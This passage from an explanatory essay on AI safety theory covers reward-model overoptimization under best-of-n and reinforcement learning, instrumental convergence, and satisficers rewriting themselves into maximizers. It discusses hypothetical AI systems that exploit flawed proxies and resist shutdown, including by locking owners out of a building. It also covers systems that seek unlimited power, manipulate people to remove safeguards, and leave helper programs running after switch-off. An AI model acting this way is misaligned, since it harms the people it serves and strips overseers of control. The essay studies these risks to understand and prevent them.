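Carey also tried quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed proxies. A car had to reach a finish line but was rewarded for moving right. A one-legged robot had to hop along but was rewarded for leaning forward. In a pinball game, players could collect points by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designers didn't want. There were 901 recorded human attempts for the car, 3,835 for the robot and 380 for pinball, and the quantilizers learned from the best-scoring fraction of these. For comparison, Carey trained one agent to imitate all the attempts and another to get as much proxy reward as it could.

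In all three tasks the reward-seeking agent got high proxy scores and performed badly. The car stayed on the hill to the right of the track, and the robot leaned over until it fell. The quantilizers did better than that agent in every task. With q = 0.01 the quantilized robot also clearly beat plain imitation, but in the other two tasks the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The claim in the paper's abstract that quantilization outperforms the baselines on these tasks is therefore too generous. Pinball was the only task to which the theoretical guarantee applied, and quantilization didn't do best on it.

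### Best-of-n and overoptimized reward models

Developers of language models often use a simpler method, *best-of-n sampling*. The model writes n responses to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and the developers keep the highest-scoring one. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) describes this as perhaps the most widely used way to improve a model's responses without further training.

Best-of-n maximizes only over its sample, and it has a bound much like the quantilizer's. A response can win only if at least one of the n draws produces it, so its chance of being the final choice is at most n times its base probability, and the expected cost is at most n times the base cost. On the hospital's plans, drawing n suggestions and keeping the one with the highest proxy score gives these results:

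| n | Chance of F | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 3.9 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 4.6 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 3.0 |
| 20 | 0.18 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 0.63 | −11.6 |

The procedure always picks the top scorer in the sample, and changing only the sample size is enough to turn a modest benefit into a serious loss.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this rise and fall in language models. Asking people to judge so many responses would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) instead. They called it the "gold" model and treated its scores as the true value. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict which of two responses the gold model would score higher. Then they selected responses by the proxy score and measured how the gold score changed.

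They used two methods of selection, best-of-n and reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model step by step to increase its reward, so it is an improver. With both methods, the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the original model and the selected responses. The change in gold score fits these curves:

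- Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The numbers α and β depend on the proxy and on the method. With best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at d = α/β. Since d is the square root of the KL divergence, losing the whole gain takes four times the KL divergence of reaching the peak. If the gold score peaked at n = 20, it would return to its starting level at an n of roughly 10,000. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, then tested it on new results up to n = 60,000.

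Larger proxy models had a smaller β, so the gold score fell less sharply. More training data also helped, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A larger language model gained less from selection but didn't overoptimize noticeably more. A penalty on KL divergence had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early.

If the proxy's only fault were independent normal noise, the gold score would never have fallen. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mostly to extremal Goodhart. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model might keep giving longer answers higher scores well past the point where length helps. Kwa and colleagues found no clear sign of heavy tails in the reward models they tested, and they also suspect that errors and true value are related. Neither paper isolates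 the cause, so this explanation remains an interpretation.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the gold model can be wrong about what people want. They also note that the systems of 2022 were too weak to manipulate their reward models deliberately, so the curves might not hold for stronger systems. In their experiment, reinforcement learning moved much further from the original model than best-of-n did for a similar gain, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare how strongly different methods select.

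Later work has confirmed the basic pattern and looked for ways around it. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) used ten training sets of between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and examined 8,192 responses per prompt. It tested both best-of-n and *exponential tilting*, which makes each response more likely according to the exponential of its proxy score, so no response is ever certain to be chosen. For both methods, the highest average gain in gold score fits a + b√(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons multiplies the data by 500, and getting the same improvement again would mean multiplying it by about another 4,000, if the fit held that far. The gold scores departed from a normal distribution on several prompts, particularly in the tails, which is a reason not to rely on the simple formula for normal noise.

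A gold model's score is still only a stand-in for quality, but *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) measured accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with right answers. With ordinary best-of-n, accuracy rose and then fell as n increased. The paper's alternative, caution, borrows from reinforcement learning the principle of pessimism, which gives an option less credit when the evidence for its value is poor. With caution, accuracy kept improving at larger n. Caution also picks by score, so taking the top of a large sample wasn't harmful in itself. Accuracy had fallen because of errors in the top scores, and correcting for those errors removed the decline.

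Others change how strictly the system selects. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) cites a proof that best-of-n exploits the reward model's errors when n is large, and uses a softer version that developers can adjust anywhere between choosing an ordinary response and choosing the top scorer. The hospital's quantilizers, which work similarly, showed that the right setting is hard to choose because it depends on true value, which the system can't observe.

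Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, judge responses by *win-rate*, the chance that one response is better than another. They argue that win-rate fits how developers train and evaluate reward models better than average true reward does. Best-of-n can still exploit errors by this standard, but they offer a variant that provably doesn't. This result is useful for a chatbot, but win-rate ignores how bad a loss is. A system that produced plan D 99 times and plan F once would have an excellent win-rate, even though the one case of F is what matters for arguments about catastrophic risk.

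### How rare is "good enough"?

The extremal argument depends on selection being strong enough to reach options where the proxy is badly wrong. Satisficers, quantilizers, sampling and gradual training can all select that strongly, so the argument doesn't require a maximizer. Maximizing guarantees the most selection pressure that a set of options allows, but that is very little if the set is three suggestions from a suggestion box.

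The hospital's satisficer ended at F once its threshold was high enough, and a request that sounds modest can set an equally demanding threshold. Suppose someone asks an AI system for any workable cure for a disease, and only one in a billion of the plans that people might propose would look workable to the system. Even if the system stops at the first plan that qualifies, finding it takes about 30 bits of selection pressure, roughly twice as much as getting the best of 60,000 responses in the experiment by Gao and colleagues.

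The result of such strong selection depends on the errors in the test. A program that checks formal mathematical proofs accepts almost no invalid ones, so someone can search through a billion candidates for one that passes and be confident that it is a proof. If the system instead picks the one plan in a billion that looks most like a cure to a committee, that plan might well be a real cure, or it might only be the most persuasive.

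## Whether only maximizers have reason to seek power

A system searching for a cure needs computers, laboratories and time, and it will fail if somebody switches it off too early. The same is true of a system with almost any other large task. Many writers on AI risk conclude that capable systems will tend to gather resources and resist shutdown, whatever their goals. This could happen even if the system's test for a cure were perfect, so the argument doesn't depend on a faulty proxy.

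The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that advanced AI systems will have "basic drives", meaning tendencies that appear unless someone explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, developed this idea into the thesis of *instrumental convergence*. He argues that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain things because these would make an agent more likely to achieve its goal, across a wide range of final goals and situations. He lists survival, keeping one's present goals, better reasoning, better technology and more resources, which later writers often group together as power. Bostrom avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an urge, and an agent can have good reason to do something without an urge to do it, as most people do when they file a tax return.

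Bostrom's definition concerns the chance of achieving a goal, which doesn't have to be open-ended. A machine that must make at least 100 paperclips will fail if it runs out of wire, so it has some reason to secure a supply. A machine that must make as many paperclips as possible has the same reason, but for longer.

### How many resources are enough?

Suppose the machine with the 100-paperclip order has a 10 percent chance of failing, and each extra unit of resources halves that chance. With n extra units, the chance of failure is 0.1/2ⁿ.

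| Units taken | Chance of failure | Gain from the last unit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | – |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| 3 | 0.0125 | 0.0125 |
| 4 | 0.00625 | 0.00625 |

If the machine maximizes its chance of success and taking resources has no downside, it always takes another unit, because the chance of failure never reaches zero. But if it accepts any plan with at least a 90 percent chance of success, it has no reason to take any. Suppose instead that taking each unit is as bad for the machine as losing one percentage point of success. The third unit still raises the chance of success by more than one point, but the fourth raises it by less, so even the maximizer stops after three.

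Some satisficers would take more than that. A satisficer that tries the least resource-intensive plans first takes four units if its standard is 99 percent. If the standard is 90 percent, all ten plans, which use zero to nine units, are good enough, so a satisficer that picks among them at random takes 4.5 units on average.

The machine that must make as many paperclips as possible has an *insatiable* goal, meaning that more resources always add value and the amount added doesn't shrink toward zero. If each unit of resources lets it make paperclips worth 0.02 to it, and acquiring that unit uses up only 0.01 of value, it never has a reason to stop.

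Bostrom thinks a very advanced agent might never stop acquiring resources, even if its goal were limited, because they would keep getting easier to get. Once it could build spacecraft that copy themselves, it could collect resources from much of the universe by launching just one. Even an agent that cared only about its home planet could use those resources to defend the planet or to calculate better ways of running it. In the paperclip example, this would be like each unit halving the loss from acquiring the next. The first unit brings a gain of 0.05 and a loss of 0.01, the second brings a gain of 0.025 and a loss of 0.005, and every later gain is also five times the loss, so the maximizer never stops. Bostrom adds that agents without such technology, or with competitors of similar strength, may find that expanding isn't worthwhile.

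A limited goal can also lead to endless checking. Armstrong expected the capped machine to recount its paperclips obsessively. In Bostrom's version, an expected-utility maximizer that has made the 32 paperclips it was asked for keeps testing them, and acquiring resources for the tests, as long as no other action has a higher expected utility.

Bostrom's example assumes that acquiring resources carries no relevant penalty for the machine. The machine would eventually stop checking if each test carried a fixed penalty, or if a rule let it accept 99 percent certainty. But a penalty only restrains a machine if it affects how well the machine meets its objective. A machine whose objective counts only paperclips will ignore its owner's electricity bill, unless an unpaid bill would stop it from making paperclips.

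### From optimal agents to retargetable ones

Alexander Turner and colleagues gave the argument a mathematical form in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). As Thorstad (2026) explains in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, their model has a finite number of states, each with its own reward. The agent moves from state to state and multiplies the value of a reward by a number γ, between 0 and 1, for every step it has to wait. The power of a state s is

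Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V(s) − R(s)].

V(s) is the total value the agent can get by acting optimally from s onward, and R(s) is the reward in s, which the agent already has. E is an average over the rewards the states might have. The factor in front converts the total into an average per step.

For example, suppose every reward is equally likely to be 0 or 1. If the agent can only go from s to one other state, where it must stay forever, s has a power of 0.5. If it can choose between two such states, the power is 0.75, because the agent gets nothing only when both rewards are 0.

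Turner and colleagues proved that states with more options tend to have more power, and that moving toward them tends to be optimal. Here "tends to" means that, for any assignment of rewards to states, at least half of the ways of shuffling those rewards among the states favor the larger set of options, leaving ties aside. An agent can't leave shutdown, so shutdown offers very few options, and optimal agents usually avoid it.

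These theorems cover only agents that follow an optimal policy, that is, maximizers. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) showed that optimality isn't necessary for a tendency to seek power, and replaced it with *retargetability*. A system is retargetable if changing its goal parameter changes which outcomes it brings about.

Let A and B be two sets of outcomes, and let θ be the goal parameter, such as a list of utilities for the outcomes. Write p(A | θ) for the chance that the system brings about an outcome in A when its parameter is θ. The system is retargetable from A to B if there is some shuffle of the parameter, written φ, such that for every θ

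p(A | θ) > p(B | θ) implies p(A | φθ) < p(B | φθ).

Whenever the system favors A, in other words, the shuffle makes it favor B.

The proof works by counting. Suppose n different shuffles all have this effect, and no two of them ever produce the same parameter. Among all the shuffled versions of θ, each one that favors A can then be turned into n versions that favor B, and no version is produced twice. So at least n times as many versions favor B as favor A. The result holds whether the system maximizes, satisfices or does something else, as long as it is retargetable.

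Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man. If the player goes left, a ghost kills it. If it goes right, it survives and can get either an apple or a cherry. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to the ghost, the apple and the cherry. The table gives the chance of survival under three decision rules. The satisficer picks at random among outcomes with a utility of at least 5, and the random chooser ignores utilities and gives each outcome an equal chance.

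| Utilities of ghost, apple, cherry | Maximizer | Satisficer | Random chooser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 5, 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 10, 0, 5 | 0 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 5, 10, 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 5, 0, 10 | 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 0, 10, 5 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 0, 5, 10 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Average | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

All three rules have the same average because none of them depends on whether an outcome is a ghost or a fruit. Each rule therefore chooses all three outcomes equally often over the six rows. Two of the three outcomes require survival, so even a player that tried to get the lowest utility would survive two-thirds of the time. Turner and Tadepalli prove similar results for a system that takes the best of several random draws, and for a quantilizer whose base distribution makes all outcomes equally likely.

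The satisficer favors survival in only two of the six arrangements and is evenly split in the other four, so the paper is slightly wrong to count it as favoring survival in two-thirds of them. The theorem still holds because it ignores ties.

They also give an example of a rule that isn't retargetable, a "stubborn" player that always goes to the ghost, whatever its utilities are. Shuffling those utilities can't change its choice, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

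Because the theorem covers so many kinds of system, its conclusion is weak. The random chooser has no goals and so no reason to survive, yet it survives as often as the maximizer. The result depends on how many outcomes lie on each side of the choice, so it can't show that a system would make any effort to stay alive.

The rules do give different results when surviving reduces the player's utility. Suppose going right takes away one point. The maximizer still survives in four of the six arrangements, because a fruit worth 10 is worth 9 after the deduction and still beats a ghost worth 5. The satisficer's average chance of survival falls to one-half, because a fruit worth 5 is now worth only 4 and no longer meets its standard. If the deduction rises to six points, the maximizer survives in only two arrangements. A maximizer will give up utility to survive whenever the fruit is still worth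 more than the ghost, while this satisficer has no reason to do so if the ghost is already good enough.

### Random moves and random destinations

The random chooser in the table picks an outcome at random and then successfully brings it about. This is why it can seek power, even though machines that act at random usually accomplish little. Turner and Tadepalli compare it to driving to a randomly chosen destination rather than turning the steering wheel at random. If nine out of ten destinations lie beyond a maze that requires ten correct turns, with four directions to choose from each time, a driver who picks a destination at random will go through the maze nine times out of ten. A driver who turns at random has about a one-in-a-million chance of getting through on the first try.

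The same distinction matters in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player starts in a room full of traps and can go up, down, left or right, or jump. Suppose that every first move except down is fatal. If a system's rewards depend only on its first move, most ways of assigning them will make it choose a fatal move, because four of the five are fatal. If its rewards depend on what the screen shows 1,000 steps later, most ways of assigning them will make it go down and then leave the room, because far more screens are possible outside the room than inside it.

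A system also has to be capable of reaching those outcomes. According to Turner and Tadepalli, the learning algorithm DQN explores too poorly to train a player that leaves the first room, so no change to the rewards can redirect it to the rest of the game. Go-Explore explores much better and can probably be redirected there. Both algorithms are improvers, and the important difference is whether training gets far enough to find the actions that lead to power. Turner and Tadepalli suspect that better learning algorithms will generally be more retargetable, since an algorithm that can learn many different tasks is more useful.

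The argument may not apply to a system that only imitates people. Such a system does what people did in its training data, so shuffling the utilities of outcomes has no effect on it. It could still be harmful, though. It will survive in Pac-Man if the recorded players survived, and it may grab resources if the people it imitates did.

The theorem covers a quantilizer if its base distribution treats all outcomes equally, but not necessarily if that distribution comes from human behavior. If one in a million plans in the base distribution involves seizing control, a quantilizer that samples from the top tenth will choose such a plan, on average, at most once in 100,000 runs.

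### Worth having and worth pursuing

Power can be useful without being worth the effort of getting it. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow gives the example of becoming a billionaire. The money would help him achieve his goals, but he is unlikely to pursue it because he values the time it would take more than the wealth. A machine whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would do worse if it stopped to gather resources on the way.

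One reply is that a superintelligent system could gather resources at very little cost. Gallow answers that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so calling the costs low assumes something about the agent's desires. The reply still has some force, because greater ability can reduce the time and energy a task takes. But how much a given delay matters to the agent depends on its goals, as it does for the machine with the milk.

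Gallow then asks what a maximizer would do if its desires were random, with no outcome more likely than another to be desirable. In a single decision with no later choices, it is as likely to prefer one act to another as the reverse. The Pac-Man example shows this if a coin toss, rather than the player, decides between the apple and the cherry. With utilities of 10, 5 and 0, going right is then worth the average of the two fruits' utilities. The maximizer goes left if the ghost is worth 10 and right if it is worth 0. If the ghost is worth 5, the two directions tie. If the player breaks ties at random, it survives half the time on average. In the original example, it survived two-thirds of the time only because it could choose the fruit.

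Gallow does find a bias toward acts that allow more choices later. He also finds a bias toward keeping one's present desires, as Bostrom expected, and a bias toward acts that leave less to chance. An example of the last bias is a choice between two acts with certain results and a third that could lead to any of a huge number of outcomes. The third act's good and bad outcomes nearly cancel out, so its expected utility is close to average. It is the best of the three only if both certain results are worse than average, which happens a quarter of the time, while each certain act is best 37.5 percent of the time.

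None of this gives random desires a general bias toward survival or resources. Gallow suggests that if an AI system were very new and disruptive, keeping it running might leave more to chance than shutting it down. He concludes that the biases he found offer at best weak support for the claim that superintelligent AI would lead to catastrophe by default.

Thorstad makes a similar distinction between having power and pursuing it, and adds a further step. He separates three claims:

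- *Goal realization*: certain things would raise the chance of achieving a wide range of goals.
- *Goal pursuit*: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- *Catastrophic goal pursuit*: a wide range of them would pursue those things so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently disempower humanity.

Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people's welfare. This reason doesn't depend on satisficing, since a maximizer whose utility function gave enough weight to fairness and welfare wouldn't rob the bank either.

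Thorstad argues that the theorems by Turner and colleagues don't establish catastrophic goal pursuit. They are mostly about avoiding shutdown, and Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents would also accumulate resources at the expense of others. He also objects to the way the theorems count states. Suppose engineers replaced the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where the agent counts sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland were big enough, the theorem would imply that most arrangements of rewards favor going there, and the danger would be easy to avoid. If a sophisticated agent would treat all of Dreamland as one dull outcome, counting states is a poor guide to what the agent will do.

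The Pac-Man table has the same weakness. If ten ghosts of different colors wait on the left, and dying to each one counts as a separate outcome, only two of the twelve outcomes require survival. An agent following any of the three rules then survives one time in six on average, although the game is just as dangerous as before.

Thorstad's last objection is that shuffling an agent's values reveals little about how that agent will behave. He uses himself as an example. He would much rather help an old woman across the street than rob her, but there are many other crimes he could commit against her, so most shuffles of his values would make him a criminal. It doesn't follow that he narrowly avoided becoming one, because his upbringing didn't assign his values at random.

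Training doesn't assign an AI system's values at random either. Turner and Tadepalli expect that different rewards would train different goals into a system, so a process that can produce many goals leaves room for many mistakes. But the probability of making a mistake depends on how training works, so counting the possible mistakes doesn't establish it. Turner and Tadepalli accept that their results don't prove anyone will build a dangerous power-seeking system. They say the results wouldn't be worrying if, for example, the system's goals matched human interests.

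Thorstad doubts that training will go wrong badly enough. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligent system that gives everyone tumors because that is the fastest way to test cancer cures. Thorstad put the idea to GPT-4o, a language model, which refused and gave moral reasons. The refusal is evidence that a system can understand unstated limits on its instructions. It is weaker evidence about what a system would do, since describing the right choice is easier than making it under pressure to finish a task.

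### Which positions give more power?

Tarsney defends part of the claim that Gallow and Thorstad criticize. He treats power as the range of *lotteries* an agent can bring about, where a lottery is a set of outcomes with a probability for each. One position gives more power than another if it offers all the same lotteries and at least one more.

If a maximizer's utilities are random, it will more likely than not choose the more powerful position. If the extra lotteries let it shift the probabilities a little further toward any outcome, it will almost certainly choose that position, and it will also accept at least a small risk to get there. Gallow complains that defining power as an ability that requires no sacrifice makes its value trivial. The last result partly answers this complaint, because Tarsney's agent will sometimes accept a risk to gain power.

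The reasoning applies only partly to satisficers. A larger range contains every acceptable lottery in the smaller one, so more power never makes a threshold harder to meet, apart from what the agent gives up to get it. But if the smaller range already contains an acceptable lottery, a satisficer gains nothing by moving to the larger one.

Many positions can't be ranked this way, even for maximizers. With ten possible outcomes, for example, one position might let the agent rule out any one outcome and leave the other nine equally likely. Another might let it raise the chance of any one outcome to 3/12 and leave the others at 1/12 each.

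| Agent | Ruling one outcome out | Making one outcome likelier |
|---|---|---|
| Nine outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0 | 1 | 0.92 |
| One outcome is worth 1 and nine are worth 0 | 0.11 | 0.25 |

The numbers are expected utilities. The agent that is easy to please prefers the first position, and the one that is hard to please prefers the second. We cannot predict which position an agent will choose unless we know something about its goals. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can avoid this problem.

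Near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty, is easier to rank. Tarsney thinks most expected-utility maximizers would have reason to seek it, unless doing so had serious downsides or their prospects were already very good. Suppose a bid for such power yields a utility of 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. A maximizer whose present prospects are worth 0.5 should try if its chance of success is above 50 percent, while one whose prospects are worth 0.99 needs a chance above 99 percent. A maximizer whose goal is easy to achieve may therefore have no reason to make the bid, unless the bid is almost free of risk.

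Tarsney expects the argument to be much less predictive in a world with many powerful agents, where nobody could gain anything like absolute power and trying to would be dangerous. One agent's power also doesn't always come at another's expense. If several friends are ordering a pizza and each would accept any topping the others suggested, each has the power to decide what they eat. Conflict arises when agents want different things and won't give way.

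Tarsney doesn't argue that real AI systems will have random goals, and he is unsure how hard it will be to give them good ones. But he points out that even a modest probability of power-seeking could be alarming. A 50% chance that the first superintelligent system would seek power, for example, would be more than enough reason to worry.

### From some power to unlimited power

Systems that aren't maximizers can also have a reason to seek power. A satisficer has a reason whenever its present means aren't enough to meet its standard, and how much power it needs depends on that standard. In the paperclip example, a satisficer that had to be 99.9999 percent sure of success would need 17 units of resources. An improver could also learn to gather resources if doing so raised its score during training.

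A system needs a further reason to seek power without limit. An insatiable goal would be enough if the benefits of more resources continued to outweigh the downsides of acquiring them. A maximizer with a limited goal could also go on forever if more resources kept improving its chances of success and the downsides either didn't count in its objective or shrank as quickly as the benefits. Otherwise the argument needs another premise, for example that the system can't reach its standard while people are able to interfere.

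That premise may be true of ordinary tasks. Suppose a machine has a 95 percent chance of completing its order if people leave it alone, but there is a 20 percent chance that they will shut it down first. Its overall chance of success is 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76. If it needs only a 70 percent chance, it has no reason to resist. If it needs 90 percent, it has a reason to reduce the chance of shutdown to about 5 percent, but no reason to reduce it further. A maximizer would have reason to reduce it to zero if doing so had no downside.

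The machine could lower the figure from 20 percent to 5 percent by showing its owners that its work is safe, or by locking them out of the building. Either would meet the standard. Building a second machine to protect the first might also meet it, even if the second machine had no such standard.

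## Whether satisficers turn into maximizers or build them

A system that accepts any plan that is good enough may stop doing so if it can edit its own program. Suppose the hospital's system accepts any plan with a proxy score of at least 6, and one of its options is to rewrite itself so that it always picks the highest-scoring plan. The rewritten system would choose F, which scores 10, so rewriting itself is an acceptable option.

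Armstrong made a general argument out of this in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*. He had in mind the expected-level rule, which accepts any option whose expected utility reaches the threshold. For an agent with utility function U, the argument has three premises:

1. An agent that maximizes U produces at least as much expected U as one that satisfices.
2. If an agent can edit itself, becoming a maximizer may be the simplest way to reach its target.
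3. Nothing in the satisficer's standard forbids this.

Armstrong concluded that we should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximizers, unless their designers have found an extremely good way to prevent every way they could become or build maximizers.

The first premise holds because a maximizer can always copy the satisficer's choice, and departs from it only for something with higher expected U. One commenter objected that a satisficer might prefer more cautious strategies and pass up lottery tickets that are worth more on average than they cost. Armstrong replied that this caution is why the satisficer produces less expected U. He allowed one exception, for worlds where other agents penalize maximizers. The premise also leaves out the resources used in searching, which the new rule would have to take into account.

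### The game show

The argument so far shows that a satisficer is allowed to become a maximizer. A commenter called BruceyB described a case in which it also has a reason to.

Sally, a satisficer with a target of 9 paperclips, is about to appear on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses the toss, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she refuses those she gets 10. Sally knows that she would accept the 9 because it meets her target, so before the toss she expects (8 + 9) / 2 = 8.5, which is below her target. If she first rewrites herself as a maximizer, she will refuse the 9 and take the 10, so she expects (8 + 10) / 2 = 9, which meets her target.

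The trouble comes from applying the same threshold at two different times. Before the toss, the possible 8 lowers her average. Once she has won, that possibility is gone and 9 looks good enough. The result depends on where the target lies:

| Target | Expected result if she stays a satisficer | If she becomes a maximizer | Reason to rewrite? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5 | 8.5 | 9 | No, she already meets the target |
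| 9 | 8.5 | 9 | Yes |
| 9.5 | 9 | 9 | No, she would refuse the 9 anyway |

She has a reason to change only if her target is above 8.5 and no higher than 9. Even then, she doesn't have to become a maximizer. If she raised her threshold to 10 for the second decision, she would refuse the 9 and expect the same average as a maximizer.

Now suppose that Sally maximizes utility capped at 9, so a tenth paperclip is worth nothing to her. Accepting the 9 gives her an expected utility of (8 + 9) / 2 = 8.5. Refusing it gives her the same, because 10 paperclips count as 9. She gains nothing by rewriting herself, and in other situations she could lose by it. An uncapped maximizer offered either 9 paperclips for certain or an even chance of 20 or none would gamble, since the gamble averages 10 paperclips. Under Sally's capped utility, the gamble is worth only 4.5.

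One critic concluded that Armstrong had created the problem by leaving the threshold outside the utility function. The critic compared this to describing an honest man as someone who wants as much money as possible and obeys the law, but can switch the law off whenever he likes. Armstrong answered that an agent with the threshold inside its utility function is already a maximizer, and the two agreed that their remaining dispute was about the word "satisficer".

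They were right about that, but the critic's formula doesn't remove Sally's reason to rewrite herself. It gives her a utility equal to the *expected* number of paperclips, capped at 9. Before the toss, staying as she is would be worth 8.5 and rewriting herself would be worth 9. To remove that reason, the cap has to apply to the number she actually receives.

Another objection was that Sally doesn't need to rewrite anything, because she can act like a maximizer if that is the best way to reach her target. This works if she chooses a whole strategy before the toss and sticks to it, because "refuse the 9 and take the 10" has an expected result of 9. Armstrong took this to mean that satisficers who choose whole strategies would behave like maximizers in many situations. He added that a satisficer with limited foresight might still rewrite itself as a precaution, in case it later failed to work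 out the right strategy. But a satisficer who chooses whole strategies isn't a maximizer in general. With a target of 8.5, both strategies are good enough, and Sally chooses between them the way she usually chooses among acceptable options.

Rewriting may also be harder than the second premise suggests. A programmer could easily change a threshold written on one line of code, but a trained neural network may have no such line. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, Salib (2023) argues that most AI systems able to improve themselves would have good reasons not to, because an improved version would threaten the original much as superhuman AI threatens people. He adds that a successor with different goals would want to keep them, so the original couldn't rely on reversing a mistake. Salib is writing about gains in ability, and a system can change its decision rule without becoming more able.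 Even then, it has to consider whether the rewritten version would pursue the same objective. If there were even a 1 percent chance that the new Sally would leave the show with nothing, rewriting would give an expected result of 0.99 × 9 = 8.91, and she would miss her target.

### Permission without a reason

An agent that already expects to meet its threshold has no reason to become a maximizer. One reply to this objection was that satisficers will often be below their thresholds. Another was that a satisficer below its threshold can make the same decisions as a maximizer without becoming one. The hospital's system is above its threshold, since it can reach 6 by choosing C. Its standard neither requires nor forbids rewriting itself.

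*Other-izing*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, calls a satisficer *reflectively consistent* because it can approve of building another satisficer, but not *reflectively stable*, because it can also approve of building a maximizer. *Reflective stability* defines a reflectively stable agent as one that builds only successors that think similarly in the relevant respect. A paperclip maximizer is reflectively stable, at least under ordinary circumstances, because it would only build other paperclip maximizers.

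Whether a satisficer uses its permission to rewrite itself as a maximizer depends on how it chooses among acceptable options. If it takes the first one it finds, it will rewrite itself only if it finds that option before any other acceptable one. If it picks at random, it has some chance of rewriting itself at each decision. If that chance is one in 1,000, there is a 63 percent chance that it will have rewritten itself at least once after 1,000 decisions.

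A satisficer that becomes a maximizer is then unlikely to change back. Armstrong explains why in *Agents that don’t become maximisers* (2017). A policy with higher expected utility passes every threshold that a lower one passes, so a satisficer can always accept a maximizer's choice, but a maximizer can't always accept a satisficer's. Small chances of self-rewriting therefore add up. A designer who relies on the system's indifference would need to exclude self-rewriting from its options or add a rule against changing its code whenever it can meet its threshold without doing so. Even that rule would let Sally rewrite herself before the game show.

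A satisficer with several thresholds may still be able to become a maximizer. An agent that needs both paperclips and pins can't safely maximize paperclips alone, because it might end up with no pins. But one reply to Armstrong's post showed how to combine such standards. Each outcome is scored by how far each quantity is above or below its standard, counting only the lower figure. If the expected score is above zero, both quantities meet their standards on average, so the agent may be free to maximize the score. But the combined standard is stricter than the two it replaces. Suppose the agent needs an average of 4 of each, and tosses a coin between 10 paperclips with no pins and 10 pins with no paperclips. It expects 5 of each, which meets both standards, but its combined score is −4 either way.

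An improver's rule may require it to become a maximizer, not just permit it to. Arbital describes a "meliorizer", an agent that keeps its current policy until it finds one with higher expected utility. If it finds that becoming a maximizer is such a policy, it must switch. This argument applies only to improvers that treat their own decision rule as something they can improve, which excludes procedures like gradient descent that never evaluate replacements for themselves.

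In *Understanding Trust*, Demski studies which properties of an agent persist when it can modify itself, and sketches some results for expected-utility maximizers. He warns that a system might also remove a safeguard by manipulating the people responsible for it. Preventing a system from editing its own code therefore doesn't guarantee that the code won't change.

### Helpers that keep working

A satisficer can also stay as it is and build a maximizer. Suppose a machine needs an expected total of at least 9 paperclips, and the easiest way to get them is to write a program that runs a factory and makes as many as possible. The program keeps going after the ninth paperclip, and the machine has no reason to stop it because the expected total is still at least 9.

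In the comments on Armstrong's post, Tim Tyler called this the actual problem with satisficers. Another commenter noted that the helper doesn't have to be a maximizer. A paperclip-making machine that copied itself could do enormous damage without comparing options.

Capping the machine's utility doesn't remove this danger. Suppose it has a 95 percent chance of making 9 paperclips by itself and a 99 percent chance with the factory program, and that it makes none if it fails. With utility capped at 9, working alone has an expected utility of 8.55 and building the program has one of 8.91. The capped machine has a reason to build the program, although the same machine gained nothing from rewriting itself in the game show. Any paperclips after the ninth leave its utility unchanged, so they give it no reason to avoid the program.

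Tyler's 2009 essay *Stopping Superintelligence* considers the problem facing someone who wants to switch such a machine off. The owner might turn off the original and then find many helpers still doing its work. The problem also depends on how far ahead the machine plans. If its goals cover what happens after it is switched off, it has a reason to leave helpers behind to manage the results. If its goals cover nothing after a certain date, it may postpone problems until then, for example by storing waste that leaks later.

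Tyler proposes several remedies. The machine should count anything it builds as part of itself, so that switching itself off includes switching off its helpers. It should keep track of outside contractors and tell them to stop. Before shutdown, it should go through a quiet period in which its utility depends on not doing its earlier work, which gives it a reason to call off anyone still working for it. People should stop and inspect it regularly. He thinks these steps would make the problem manageable, though he expects owners to be reluctant to turn off such a useful machine.

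The equivalent for the paperclip machine would be a second standard, such as "every helper has stopped by Friday". This would exclude the factory program if the machine's designers can define a helper.

### Why the ban is hard to write

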